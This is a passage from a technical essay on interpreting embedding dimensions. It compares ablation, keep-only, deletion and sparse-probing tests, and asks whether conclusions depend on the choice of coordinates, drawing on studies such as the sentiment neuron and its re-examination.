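Some of dimension 31's apparent importance may also have come from zero ablation, if its average value is far from zero. Retraining avoids this problem because a retrained network can learn new intercepts. But the networks had two hidden layers and could combine the remaining dimensions nonlinearly, so a linear classifier might have lost more accuracy.

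### Dropout changes which dimensions dominate

Li and colleagues also trained the GloVe networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dimensions 31 and 26 became much less important on most tasks, though they still stood out for frequency. All the networks started from the same GloVe vectors, so the training method, as in AlexNet, caused importance to spread more evenly across dimensions.

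The networks that relied more evenly on their dimensions mostly performed worse. Part-of-speech accuracy fell from 91.2% to 85.7%, and the frequency error more than doubled, to 0.861. Only suffix prediction improved. A flat histogram is therefore not a sign of a better classifier, and an analyst who wants a classifier that doesn't depend on one dimension may have to give up some accuracy.

### The sentiment neuron

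The second case began with a network trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) used the network's internal state at the end of a text, a list of 4,096 numbers, as an embedding, and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to tell positive texts from negative ones. The classifier scored 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, up from the previous best of 90.2%.

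OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the classifier used "surprisingly few" of the 4,096 dimensions. One of them, which the researchers named the sentiment neuron, strongly predicted sentiment by itself. Its values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, a threshold on this dimension alone gave 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier using all the dimensions. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that this dimension holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains.

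The small number of dimensions in the classifier was weak evidence for this, since an L1 penalty often drops dimensions that nearly duplicate ones it keeps. The threshold result is much better evidence because it measures how well the dimension classifies on its own, so no penalty on the other 4,095 weights can affect it.

### Retraining without the sentiment neuron

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether a classifier needs the sentiment neuron. Using the network that Radford and colleagues had released, they trained classifiers on all the dimensions, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on everything except that neuron. They did this for SST, IMDB, a set of short film reviews (MR) and a set of customer reviews (CR).

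| Dimensions used in training | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |

The refit drop for the sentiment neuron is between 0.5 and 0.7 points on three datasets and -0.11 points on SST. The SST difference amounts to only about two sentences in a test set of roughly 1,800, though Donnelly and Roegiest say that the neuron appears to hinder performance there. On every dataset, the other 4,095 dimensions together did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

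They repeated the test on SST and IMDB, removing one dimension at a time and training a new classifier after each removal. The best result on SST was 92.15%, an improvement of 0.39 points. The dimension removed in that run was only slightly better than chance when used by itself. They conclude that some dimensions hinder the classifier.

Chance could easily produce that result. A gain of 0.39 points means about seven more sentences classified correctly. If retraining without an irrelevant dimension changed only four decisions on average, each as likely to become right as wrong, the largest gain among 4,096 such removals would typically be seven or eight sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest also found that removing several of the supposedly harmful dimensions together brought no substantial improvement, which is what we'd expect if most of the single gains were noise. Their own explanation is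 that the full classifier can "learn around" these dimensions.

They next removed dimensions cumulatively on SST, in descending order of their weights in a classifier trained on all the dimensions. Accuracy stayed above that of the sentiment neuron alone until about 100 dimensions were left, and then fell steeply. This result describes only one order of removal. It doesn't show that a classifier always needs 100 dimensions to match the sentiment neuron, since some other single dimensions came close to its accuracy.

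To see whether the choice of dimensions mattered, they trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 random dimensions. Most beat the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of the classifiers' distribution. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment neuron, so about 24 of the classifiers would have used it. The rest relied on sentiment information in other dimensions.

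### Why "almost all of the signal" and "not necessary" are both right

Radford and colleagues tested whether the sentiment neuron is sufficient, meaning that a classifier can do well using it alone. Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether it is necessary by deleting it. A dimension can be sufficient but unnecessary if the other dimensions together hold the same information.

The table supports both claims. If chance is 50%, the sentiment neuron alone achieves 98% of the full classifier's gain over chance on IMDB (41.46 of 42.28 points), and the other dimensions achieve 99%. These shares add up to far more than 100% because they overlap, so neither is the fraction of the information stored in those dimensions.

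"Almost all" describes some datasets better than others. On SST, the sentiment neuron alone achieves 92% of the full embedding's gain over chance, but the error rate rises from 8.24% to 11.48%, or 39% more mistakes. On IMDB, using the neuron alone leads to only 11% more mistakes. Radford and colleagues based their claim on IMDB, where the neuron does best.

Donnelly and Roegiest go too far in the other direction when they say that the sentiment neuron doesn't contain all or most of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment. On its own, the neuron classifies 91.46% of IMDB reviews correctly, so it contains most of the information the full classifier uses on that dataset. The random sets show that 100 other dimensions together can do better than this one, but not that this one lacks most of the information. The paper's more careful conclusion, that a meaningful amount of sentiment information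 lies outside the neuron, follows from the deletion test.

Neither paper reports the fixed-weight drop for the sentiment neuron. It would probably have been the largest drop in the histogram, because the neuron had an unusually large weight and its values differed widely between positive and negative reviews. An analyst could correctly have concluded that the classifier depended on the neuron. The refit drops show that removing the neuron would not remove sentiment from the embedding, although the histogram might have suggested that it would.

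A histogram of refit drops would have misled in the opposite way, because on SST the sentiment neuron would have appeared just below zero, among the dimensions that seem to do harm. The histogram would not have shown that this dimension could correctly classify 88.52% of the sentences by itself. We therefore need a third measurement, which I'll call a *keep-only test*. It measures the accuracy of a classifier that has only the chosen dimension or dimensions.

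### What else affects the sentiment neuron's dominance

The sentiment neuron has reappeared when the network was retrained. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own version and found a dimension that strongly predicted sentiment. Its sign was reversed from the original, as it was in an earlier reproduction by the chip company Nvidia.

A dimension's dominance depends on how the analyst turns a text into one embedding. Radford and colleagues used the network's state after the last character. When Donnelly and Roegiest instead averaged the same network's states over the whole text, more dimensions received large weights. With averaging, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 88.03% on SST but rose from 92.28% to 92.82% on IMDB.

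Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the final state is very sensitive to how a text ends. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence reduced the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, while adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. The accuracy of the classifiers that used averaged states hardly changed. In the deletion test, a refit drop near zero shows only that two classifiers do equally well on the held-out examples. The classifiers could still differ on altered texts, and Donnelly and Roegiest did not repeat the deletion test on those.

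### Evidence from newer embeddings

The closest recent counterpart is a study by Takeshita and colleagues, which measured how much classification scores dropped after removing a dimension and retraining the classifier. None of the 7,808 dimensions in their six encoders was hard to replace. The average scores after each removal all lie within about 0.3 points of one another for E5-Mistral, and within about 0.1 points for each of the other five encoders.

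Averages over 12 tasks could hide a larger loss on one task. E5-large's average scores span 0.06 points, so a loss confined to one task could be at most about 0.7 points, unless gains on other tasks offset it. The largest refit drop for the sentiment neuron is about the same size.

This is only a partial replication because Takeshita and colleagues did not measure fixed-weight drops. We therefore don't know whether the original classifiers had dominant dimensions that retraining made dispensable, or had no dominant dimensions at all. Finding out would require measuring the drops both with fixed weights and after retraining, on the same classifiers.

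*The power of context* (2026) includes a test similar to the one with random sets. It trained random forests on 200-dimensional word embeddings to choose between near-synonyms in Hindi. Accuracy was slightly above 80% with the first 50 dimensions and grew only slowly as more were added. Choosing the dimensions at random gave a similar, though more uneven, curve. Random forests are not linear classifiers, but the result again suggests that many different sets of dimensions can serve the same purpose.

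Fukuhata and Kano found the same with much smaller sets of dimensions. On their film-review task, the four runner-up pairs did at least as well on test data as the pair that scored best on validation data, scoring between 94.2% and 94.8%. Five full models trained from different random starting points varied by about as much, from 94.3% to 95.0%. If several pairs are each nearly sufficient, finding one doesn't show that the others are unimportant.

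Some recent work still tests mainly whether a subset of dimensions is sufficient for classification. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, looked for dimensions of BERT embeddings that encode properties such as negation. They ranked the dimensions by combining statistical tests, then trained logistic regressions on the highest-ranked ones, adding one at a time until accuracy reached at least 95% of the full embedding's accuracy. For negation, the selected dimensions gave an accuracy of 93.3%.

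Karwa and Singh also trained classifiers on the 100 lowest-ranked dimensions to check that these held little relevant information. But BERT has 768 dimensions, so this check leaves out the hundreds in the middle of the ranking, which might be able to replace the top ones. Applying Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion test to all the top-ranked dimensions together would show whether they can.

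## How can a small sufficient set of dimensions be found and checked?

Ranking dimensions one at a time and keeping the top few can fail to find a small sufficient set, because the ranking ignores how dimensions combine.

### Why the top of a ranking need not be the best set

Suppose an embedding has four dimensions. Dimensions 1 and 2 hold the same number, the label plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. Dimensions 3 and 4 each hold the label plus separate noise with standard deviation 2. A classifier trained on all four with a light L2 penalty has weights in the ratio 2:2:1:1 and is right 89.0% of the time.

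| Dimension | Accuracy when used alone | Fixed-weight drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 84.1% | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 69.1% | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 69.1% | 2.1 points |

Keeping the two dimensions that score highest on their own selects the two copies, which together score 84.1%, no better than one copy alone. Keeping the two whose removal lowers accuracy most selects dimensions 3 and 4, which together score only 76.0%. This ranking misses the copies because the classifier can still use one when the other is removed. The best pair is one copy plus dimension 3 or 4, which scores 86.8%, but neither ranking puts such a pair at the top.

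Some pairs of individually important dimensions also performed poorly together in a real network. For the film-review task, Fukuhata and Kano identified the five dimensions whose removal from their best sets of three lowered accuracy the most, then tested all ten pairs. Accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 93.6%. They left the classifier's weights unchanged, so a badly placed threshold may explain some of the low scores.

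Trying every set of dimensions is impossible unless the sets are very small. With 768 dimensions, there are about 2 × 10²² sets of ten. Practical methods therefore search only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

### Cumulative ablation

Cumulative ablation removes dimensions one after another in ranked order and plots accuracy against the number removed. The table gives these accuracies for the four dimensions above, with the weights held fixed.

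| Number removed | Largest drop first (3, 4, 1, 2) | Smallest drop first (1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 87.6% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If the ranking were good, accuracy would fall faster when the top-ranked dimensions were removed first than when the bottom-ranked ones were. Here, removing the two lowest-ranked dimensions lowers accuracy more than removing the two highest-ranked. Running the curve in both directions therefore checks a ranking with little computation.

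After three removals, accuracy is 84.1% in one column and 69.1% in the other, so neither column alone shows how many dimensions the classifier needs.

### The keep-only test, with and without retraining

An analyst can run a keep-only test in two ways. One is to keep the classifier's original weights and replace each dimension outside the chosen set with its mean. The other is to train a new classifier on only the chosen dimensions.

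In the example, the fitted classifier is 85.6% accurate when it uses only dimensions 1 and 3, and retraining it on those dimensions raises accuracy to 86.8%. The original classifier split the strong signal's weight between two copies, so the remaining copy has only half the weight it now needs. A claim that a set of dimensions is sufficient for the task must be based on accuracy after retraining, because that shows how much class information the dimensions hold.

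The analyst also has to decide how much lost accuracy is acceptable. Karwa and Singh stopped at 95% of the full embedding's accuracy, and report that most linguistic properties needed fewer than 12 of BERT's 768 dimensions, though definiteness ("the bird" against "a bird") needed 25. For factuality ("the car is red" against "the car could be red"), four were enough. But the full embedding scored 99.75% on factuality, so a set of dimensions could meet the 95% threshold with an accuracy of 94.8%, making about 21 times as many errors as the full embedding.

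The same rule is almost meaningless for a classifier near chance. In a control task with unrelated sentence pairs, the full embedding scored 52%, and a single dimension met the target. Reporting the share of the gain over chance, together with the error rate, avoids both problems.

### Greedy selection

Greedy forward selection tries each dimension alone and keeps the best. It then tries adding each remaining dimension, again keeps the best, and repeats this until the set is large enough. In the four-dimensional example, it first picks one of the two copies. Adding the other copy gains nothing, so it adds dimension 3 or 4, which gives the best pair.

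Forward selection can miss suppressors, which help only in combination. In the earlier suppressor example, x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, where the noise d has standard deviation 3. If a third dimension holds the label plus separate noise with standard deviation 2, forward selection takes it first because it scores 69.1% alone, then adds dimension 1 and reaches 72.6%. It misses the pair of dimensions 1 and 2, which scores 100%.

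Greedy backward selection starts with all the dimensions and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers accuracy least, retraining each time. It finds the best pair in both examples. In the first, it removes one copy without lowering accuracy. Retraining then gives the other copy the full weight, so removing it would cause a large drop. In the second, it discards the third dimension because the other two together already classify perfectly.

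Backward selection takes far more computation than forward selection. To choose 10 of 768 dimensions, it requires 295,241 training runs, compared with 7,635 for forward selection. The early steps of backward selection also compare hundreds of tiny differences in accuracy, so noise can determine which dimensions are removed first.

A common shortcut, recursive feature elimination, trains one classifier per step and removes the dimension with the smallest weight. Karwa and Singh used it as part of their ranking. The method requires the dimensions to be on comparable scales. If it drops several dimensions at each step, it can remove both copies of a duplicated signal.

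Forward selection takes much less computation with a classifier that models each class as a multivariate normal distribution, as *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* does. One fit works for every subset of dimensions, because leaving out a dimension only requires deleting its entries from the means and covariances. This works badly when the dimensions are far from normally distributed.

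### L1 and elastic-net paths

As an L1 penalty gets stronger, more of the classifier's weights become exactly zero. Researchers call the resulting sequence of sets of remaining dimensions a *path*. The path includes sets of many sizes, each found with one training run, but the penalty also shrinks the remaining weights. To correct this, analysts usually train a new classifier on the selected dimensions with a light L2 penalty.

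L1's tendency to keep only one of several copies is useful for finding a small set. The elastic net adds an L2 penalty:

loss + λ₁ Σⱼ|wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼwⱼ²

The elastic net's L2 penalty keeps strongly correlated dimensions together, so the selected sets are larger than with L1 alone but tend to change less from one sample to the next. L1 is therefore better for finding a small sufficient set, while the elastic net is more useful for finding which other dimensions carry the same signal.

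### Sparse probing

A *k-sparse probe* is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained such probes on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 properties of text, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of named people. They applied the probes to neurons inside the models' layers, not to dimensions of a finished embedding.

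They compared several ways of choosing the k neurons and retrained a logistic regression on each choice. The simplest method chose the neurons whose mean activations differed most between the classes. Another chose the neurons with the largest weights in an L1-regularised classifier. The most elaborate, *optimal sparse probing*, searched for the set with the provably lowest training loss. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples found, and has a maximum of 1.

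| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The choice between the serious methods makes little difference here, and the simplest takes a fraction of a second. Eight random neurons also do surprisingly well, scoring 0.755. Each figure is for the best layer, which raises the random neurons' score too.

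The optimal method often reached its one-minute time limit, and it searched only the 50 neurons with the largest differences in class means, while the other methods used the top 1,024 by the same measure. Filtering by this measure discards pure suppressors before the search begins because their class means are equal, so the comparison can't measure how much including them would help.

The best selection method depends on how many neurons are selected. In Gurnee and colleagues' results, the difference in means did best on average for one or two neurons, and L1 did best for three or more. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated the comparison with correlated concepts and found instead that L1 did better with few neurons and that the difference in means generally overtook it between five and ten.

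Some properties have no small sufficient set. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, small sets of neurons performed poorly. Accuracy kept rising until the sets had about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer.

### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Researchers often test a ranking of dimensions with the same type of classifier that produced it. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) shows that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier, because a high or low score may reflect the classifier rather than the ranking.

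They studied word embeddings from a multilingual version of BERT across 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical attribute (such as tense or gender). They ranked the 768 dimensions in three ways: by a linear classifier's weights, by greedy selection with the normal-distribution classifier, and by differences between class means. They then tested both classifiers with each ranking, its reverse and a random order.

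In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, one classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other did with its best dimensions. In some of these cases, the normal-distribution classifier did better partly because it memorised words. Antverg and Belinkov detected this by giving each word a random label and finding that this classifier learned the labels more easily than the linear one did. In other cases, the normal-distribution classifier failed because the dimensions were not normally distributed.

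Using the same classifier for every ranking gives a fairer comparison. With small sets, the linear classifier was more accurate on the dimensions chosen by greedy selection than on those with its own largest weights, but with larger sets the reverse was true. The small-set result fits the duplicated-signal example, since greedy selection accounts for the dimensions already in the set.

Antverg and Belinkov's remedy is to test every ranking with at least two classifiers, including one unrelated to the ranking, and to test reversed and random orders as well. An analyst who compares an ablation ranking with L1 selection should likewise train the same final classifier on both sets of dimensions.

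### Two dimensions of fine-tuned BERT

The strongest evidence for very small sets seems to come from Fukuhata and Kano's experiments with fine-tuned BERT on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They tried random pairs of dimensions (14,726 for the smaller tasks and 2,945 for the three largest) without retraining the final classifier, and ranked the pairs on validation data. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on all 768 dimensions with BERT frozen.

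| Task | All dimensions | Best pair, validation | Best pair, test | All dimensions, BERT frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.2% | 78.4% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.1% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 73.5% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 83.2% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 54.5% |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 67.5% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 59.6% |

Two dimensions fall 8.1 points short on MNLI. That task has three classes instead of two, and the search covered fewer pairs for it. The best of 752 random sets of three dimensions scored 78.8% on MNLI, so part of the gap comes from using only two dimensions.

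Fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the success on SST-2, because it can place the class information in many dimensions at once. Good sets were common after fine-tuning, since the best of only 75 random triples scored 94.3%. Two dimensions of the fine-tuned network did far better than all 768 of the frozen one, but the frozen figures may be too low. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the frozen network scored exactly zero on a measure where zero means no better than chance, which suggests that its classifier had barely trained.

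Choosing the best of thousands of sets on validation data also favors sets that scored well by chance. The best RTE pair beat the full embedding on validation data but lost 5.1 points on test data. RTE's validation split has only about 280 examples, so each accuracy measured on it has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

The bias tends to grow with the number of sets tried. For RTE, the five best triples out of 75 averaged 1.8 points higher on validation data than on test data. For the five best out of 75,202, the difference was 4.1 points. The wider search still found better sets, since average test accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.1%, but the validation scores exaggerated the improvement. Fukuhata and Kano also report test scores, so their main comparisons avoid this bias.

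### When one outlier dimension is enough

After fine-tuning, even one dimension can be nearly sufficient. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* defines an outlier dimension as one with at least five times the average variance. The paper describes fine-tuning eight models on five two-class GLUE tasks, taking the dimension with the highest variance in each, and using training data to choose a threshold and the class to predict on each side of it.

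In GPT-2, the highest-variance dimension alone averaged 79.7% across the five tasks, against 81.9% for the full model. On SST-2 the two were almost equal, at 91.7% and 91.8%. In BERT, the highest-variance dimension averaged 69.4%, against 83.6% for the full model. Choosing the highest-variance dimension therefore does not reliably give a sufficient set.

The paper also tested every dimension and found that high variance usually went with high accuracy. Fine-tuning alone could produce this pattern, because moving two classes apart along a dimension increases its variance. BERT's best single dimension averaged 82.2%, but the best dimensions were chosen using the same evaluation data that produced their scores. The best dimension beat the full model in seven cases, five of them on RTE, where the small evaluation set makes high scores by chance most likely.

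Classifying with a threshold on one dimension, as with the sentiment neuron, tests only whether that dimension is sufficient. It doesn't show that the dimension held the class information before fine-tuning.

### Different sets can do the same job

A small set can also be sufficient in a frozen network. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trained classifiers to tell human writing from the output of six language models. They joined the outputs of BERT's 12 layers into one embedding with 9,216 dimensions. For each language model, they applied L1 selection to 15 overlapping training samples and kept the dimensions selected in at least 12 of the 15.

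The selection kept 45 to 62 dimensions per model. A classifier restricted to them scored 86.5% to 97.2%, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for one using all 9,216. Yet replacing the selected dimensions with their means in the full classifier lowered its score by at most 0.11 points for five of the six models and by 1.06 points for the sixth. Doing the same to random sets of equal size lowered it by 0.06 points or less. Since the score barely fell for five models even without retraining, the remaining 9,000 dimensions must hold much the same information.

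Blicharz and Grunwald also measured how much the selected sets overlapped, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of dimensions two sets share by the number that appear in either. Two sets of ten with six in common have an index of 6/14, or 0.43. The index for their sets averaged 0.67 to 0.76, against less than 0.01 expected by chance. These figures probably overstate how stable the selection is, because the training samples shared at least three quarters of their texts and the researchers had chosen the penalty strength to make the overlap high.

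In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that predict false answers and found less stable sets. L1 selected 4 to 10 of the 348,160 neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B for each of three question sets. Across resampled training data, the average Jaccard index was 0.45 to 0.69. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set. When the researchers retrained with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-weighted neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection reappeared.

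A selected set of neurons can be useful even when it overlaps little with sets selected on other data. The neurons selected on general web questions and those selected on biomedical questions did not overlap at all, yet the web-question classifier ranked a false biomedical answer above a true one about 81% of the time. Its threshold did not transfer, however, and its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was only 54%. Cavus and colleagues conclude that a set can predict well without being the only place that holds the information.

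### A checking protocol

The following procedure guards against lucky choices and shows whether other dimensions could replace the chosen ones.

1. Divide the examples into training, selection and test parts. Rank the dimensions and fit the classifiers on the training part, choose the set and its size on the selection part, and use the test part only once.
2. Train a new classifier on the chosen dimensions and report its test accuracy beside that of the full embedding. Check the difference with McNemar's test.
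3. Draw many random sets of the same size, train the same kind of classifier on each, and report where the chosen set falls in their distribution.
4. Remove the chosen set and measure accuracy again, both with fixed weights and after retraining. Do the same with the random sets.
5. Repeat the whole selection with different seeds and resampled training data. Report the range of accuracies and the average overlap between the selected sets, along with the overlap expected by chance.

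Comparison with random sets prevented a mistaken conclusion about the sentiment neuron, and it matters even more for highly redundant embeddings. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found encoders whose first eight dimensions classified almost as well as thousands, so good accuracy from eight carefully chosen dimensions would be unremarkable for those encoders. Random sets also help in choosing how many dimensions to include. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that L1-selected neurons beat random ones by a wider margin as the sets became smaller, so a good result with a large set may be weak evidence for the selection method.

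Keep-only and removal accuracy need to appear together because each has a different meaning depending on the other:

| Accuracy with only the set | Accuracy without it, after retraining | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The set is sufficient, but other dimensions can replace it |
| High | Low | The set is sufficient, and the rest can't replace it |
| Low | Low | The task needs dimensions both inside and outside the set |
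| Low | High | The set is neither sufficient nor necessary |

If repeated selections overlap little but score equally well, each is one of several sufficient sets. Correlated dimensions may be substituting for one another, so it helps to check whether each dimension in one set correlates strongly with a dimension in another. To find the alternatives, Gurnee and colleagues suggest *iterative pruning*, which deletes the selected units, searches again among the rest, and repeats until accuracy falls.

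## Does the result depend on the choice of coordinates?

The result depends heavily on the coordinates. Rotating an embedding together with the classifier's weights doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, but it can turn a histogram with one large drop into one with hundreds of tiny drops, or the reverse.

### The same classifier in rotated coordinates

A rotation replaces each dimension with a weighted mix of all the dimensions and preserves lengths and angles. Mathematically, it multiplies the embedding by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ = I, the identity matrix. If we apply the same rotation to the weights, every score stays the same:

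(Qw)·(Qx) + b = wᵀQᵀQx + b = w·x + b

Suppose dimension 1 of a two-dimensional embedding holds the label y, and dimension 2 holds unrelated, normally distributed noise u with standard deviation 0.5. The classifier has weights 1 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

x₁′ = (y − u)/√2 and x₂′ = (y + u)/√2

and turns the weights into 0.71 and 0.71. For an example with y = 1 and u = 0.4, the embedding changes from (1, 0.4) to (0.42, 0.99), and the score is 1 in both cases.

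| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both dimensions | 100% | 100% |
| Drop for dimension 1 | 50 points | 2.3 points |
| Drop for dimension 2 | 0 | 2.3 points |
| Drop for both together | 50 points | 50 points |

The drops after refitting are the same as the drops with fixed weights here, so retraining doesn't avoid the problem. The rotation has also made the two dimensions redundant, which the original pair was not. Each new dimension encodes the label with a little noise, so either can nearly replace the other.

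The effect is much larger in high dimensions. Take a 768-dimensional embedding in which dimension 1 has a mean of 1.28 in one class and −1.28 in the other, and every dimension has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only dimension 1 is right 90% of the time. Zeroing that dimension lowers accuracy by 40 points, and zeroing any other has no effect. After a random rotation, zeroing one dimension lowers accuracy by about 0.015 points on average, and the largest of the 768 drops is typically about 0.16 points. The even-spread model described earlier is this same embedding, rotated so that every dimension gets the same weight.

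We can also choose the rotation to make any two-class linear classifier depend on a single dimension. If the first axis points along the weight vector w, the score becomes

s = ‖w‖x₁′ + b

and all the other weights are zero. Ablating that one dimension leaves the same score for every example, so the classifier gives them all the same answer. With K classes, decisions depend only on differences between K weight vectors, so K − 1 axes are enough. "The classifier depends on one dimension" is therefore true of every two-class linear classifier in some coordinate system. It becomes an interesting claim only if there is a reason to care about the particular axes.

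Reordering the dimensions, reversing their signs or rescaling them doesn't change any fixed-weight drop. But principal component analysis, a common preprocessing step, rotates the data, so a histogram computed afterward describes the components rather than the original dimensions.

The penalty used in training matters too. Rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so training with an L2 penalty on rotated embeddings gives the same classifier with its weights rotated. The sum of absolute weights does change, from 1 to 1.41 in the two-dimensional example, so an L1 penalty favours classifiers that use few of the axes the analyst has chosen.

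### When the given axes mean something

A network's own axes have a special role if it processes each dimension separately. For example, the nonlinear function ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. Rotating the input to a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, even if we rotate the output back. The recurrent network that contained the sentiment neuron also applied nonlinear functions to each dimension of its state.

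In a purely linear stage, no set of coordinates is special. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream. Later layers mostly access the stream by multiplying it by matrices. We could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in those matrices, and leave the network's output unchanged. Likewise, if a text encoder is trained only on cosine similarity, rotating its embeddings doesn't change the training objective.

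Training can still make the axes of such a stream stand out. Caples, in a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some dimensions are far larger than others, although mathematical theories of transformers predict that no dimension is more important than any other. Anthropic researchers ruled out several causes and hypothesised that the optimiser Adam is responsible. Adam scales the update to each parameter separately, so rotating the parameters would change the course of training. The 1.4-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier is consistent with this hypothesis, since it was trained with a different algorithm and did not develop the usual outliers.

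GloVe may be another example. Its training objective depends on the word vectors only through their dot products, which rotation preserves, so nothing in the objective would make dimension 31 dominate. But its developers trained it with AdaGrad, which also scales each parameter's updates separately.

Analysts can test whether the information a classifier uses lines up with the original axes. They train the classifier with an L2 penalty, because an L1 penalty would favour those axes during training and bias the comparison. They then apply many random rotations to the embeddings and weights together, and compute the mean-ablation drops after each one. If the largest drop on the original axes is much bigger than the largest drops after rotation, the original axes are special for this task. If it is about the same, the histogram of drops describes an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

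### Are linguistic properties aligned with the axes?

Embeddings often encode a property of language in a few directions that are spread across many dimensions. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) trained a matrix to compress each embedding from BERT or an older language model, ELMo, to d numbers. They then trained a small nonlinear probe on those numbers and looked for the smallest d that came within 5 points of the best accuracy. For distinguishing 45 parts of speech, the smallest d for BERT was between 4 and 10, depending on the layer, and each number could be any weighted combination of the 768 dimensions.

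They then asked how many of the original dimensions the probe needed. They started from a compression to ten numbers, zeroed each input dimension in turn, permanently removed the one whose removal reduced accuracy least, and repeated the process without retraining. For parts of speech, they could remove about a third of the 768 dimensions from any layer without a significant drop in accuracy. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy in some layers began to fall immediately. The probes needed more than half of the dimensions.

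Hernandez and Andreas point out that this is an upper bound, since a greedy search can miss smaller sets. The fixed weights probably raise the bound a lot. Nothing in training encouraged the compression to use few dimensions, so it could have spread its weights over many redundant ones. Karwa and Singh, who retrained their classifiers, usually needed fewer than 12 BERT dimensions, though for simpler tasks. The experiment therefore shows that these probes depended on many dimensions, but it doesn't rule out good probes that use fewer.

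*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) argues for the original axes, claiming that each dimension of a transformer's hidden state carries meaning through its sign. For a category such as animals, the method takes 50 example words and finds the dimensions that are usually positive, or usually negative, for those words but not for the rest of the vocabulary. It then scores a new word by the share of those dimensions that have the expected sign.

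In the language model Qwen 3.5-4B, this count identified 175 categories with an average AUC of 0.981. (AUC is the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member.) Logistic regression did slightly better, at 0.9997, and 99.9% of the weights checked had the sign the count had assigned. Nalagatla concludes that learning a rotation gains almost nothing.

Counting signs can also work in rotated coordinates, so good results from it don't show that the original axes are special. In the even-spread model, predicting the class from whether most of the 768 dimensions are positive gives about 85% accuracy, against 90% for the best linear classifier. Those axes are a rotation of axes on which a single dimension holds all the information about the class. Comparing the sign counts with counts after random rotations would test whether the original axes are special.

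An unlabelled search in Qwen 3.5-4B found features that used, on average, about 900 of its 2,560 dimensions. So even if Nalagatla is right, a histogram of the drops from ablating each dimension alone could be as flat as in the even-spread model.

### Neurons are not embedding dimensions

In late 2026, researchers debated whether individual neurons inside a network's layers are meaningful. These neurons are different from the dimensions of an output embedding. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as a unit in the middle of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each word position separately. They measure its activation after the nonlinear function.

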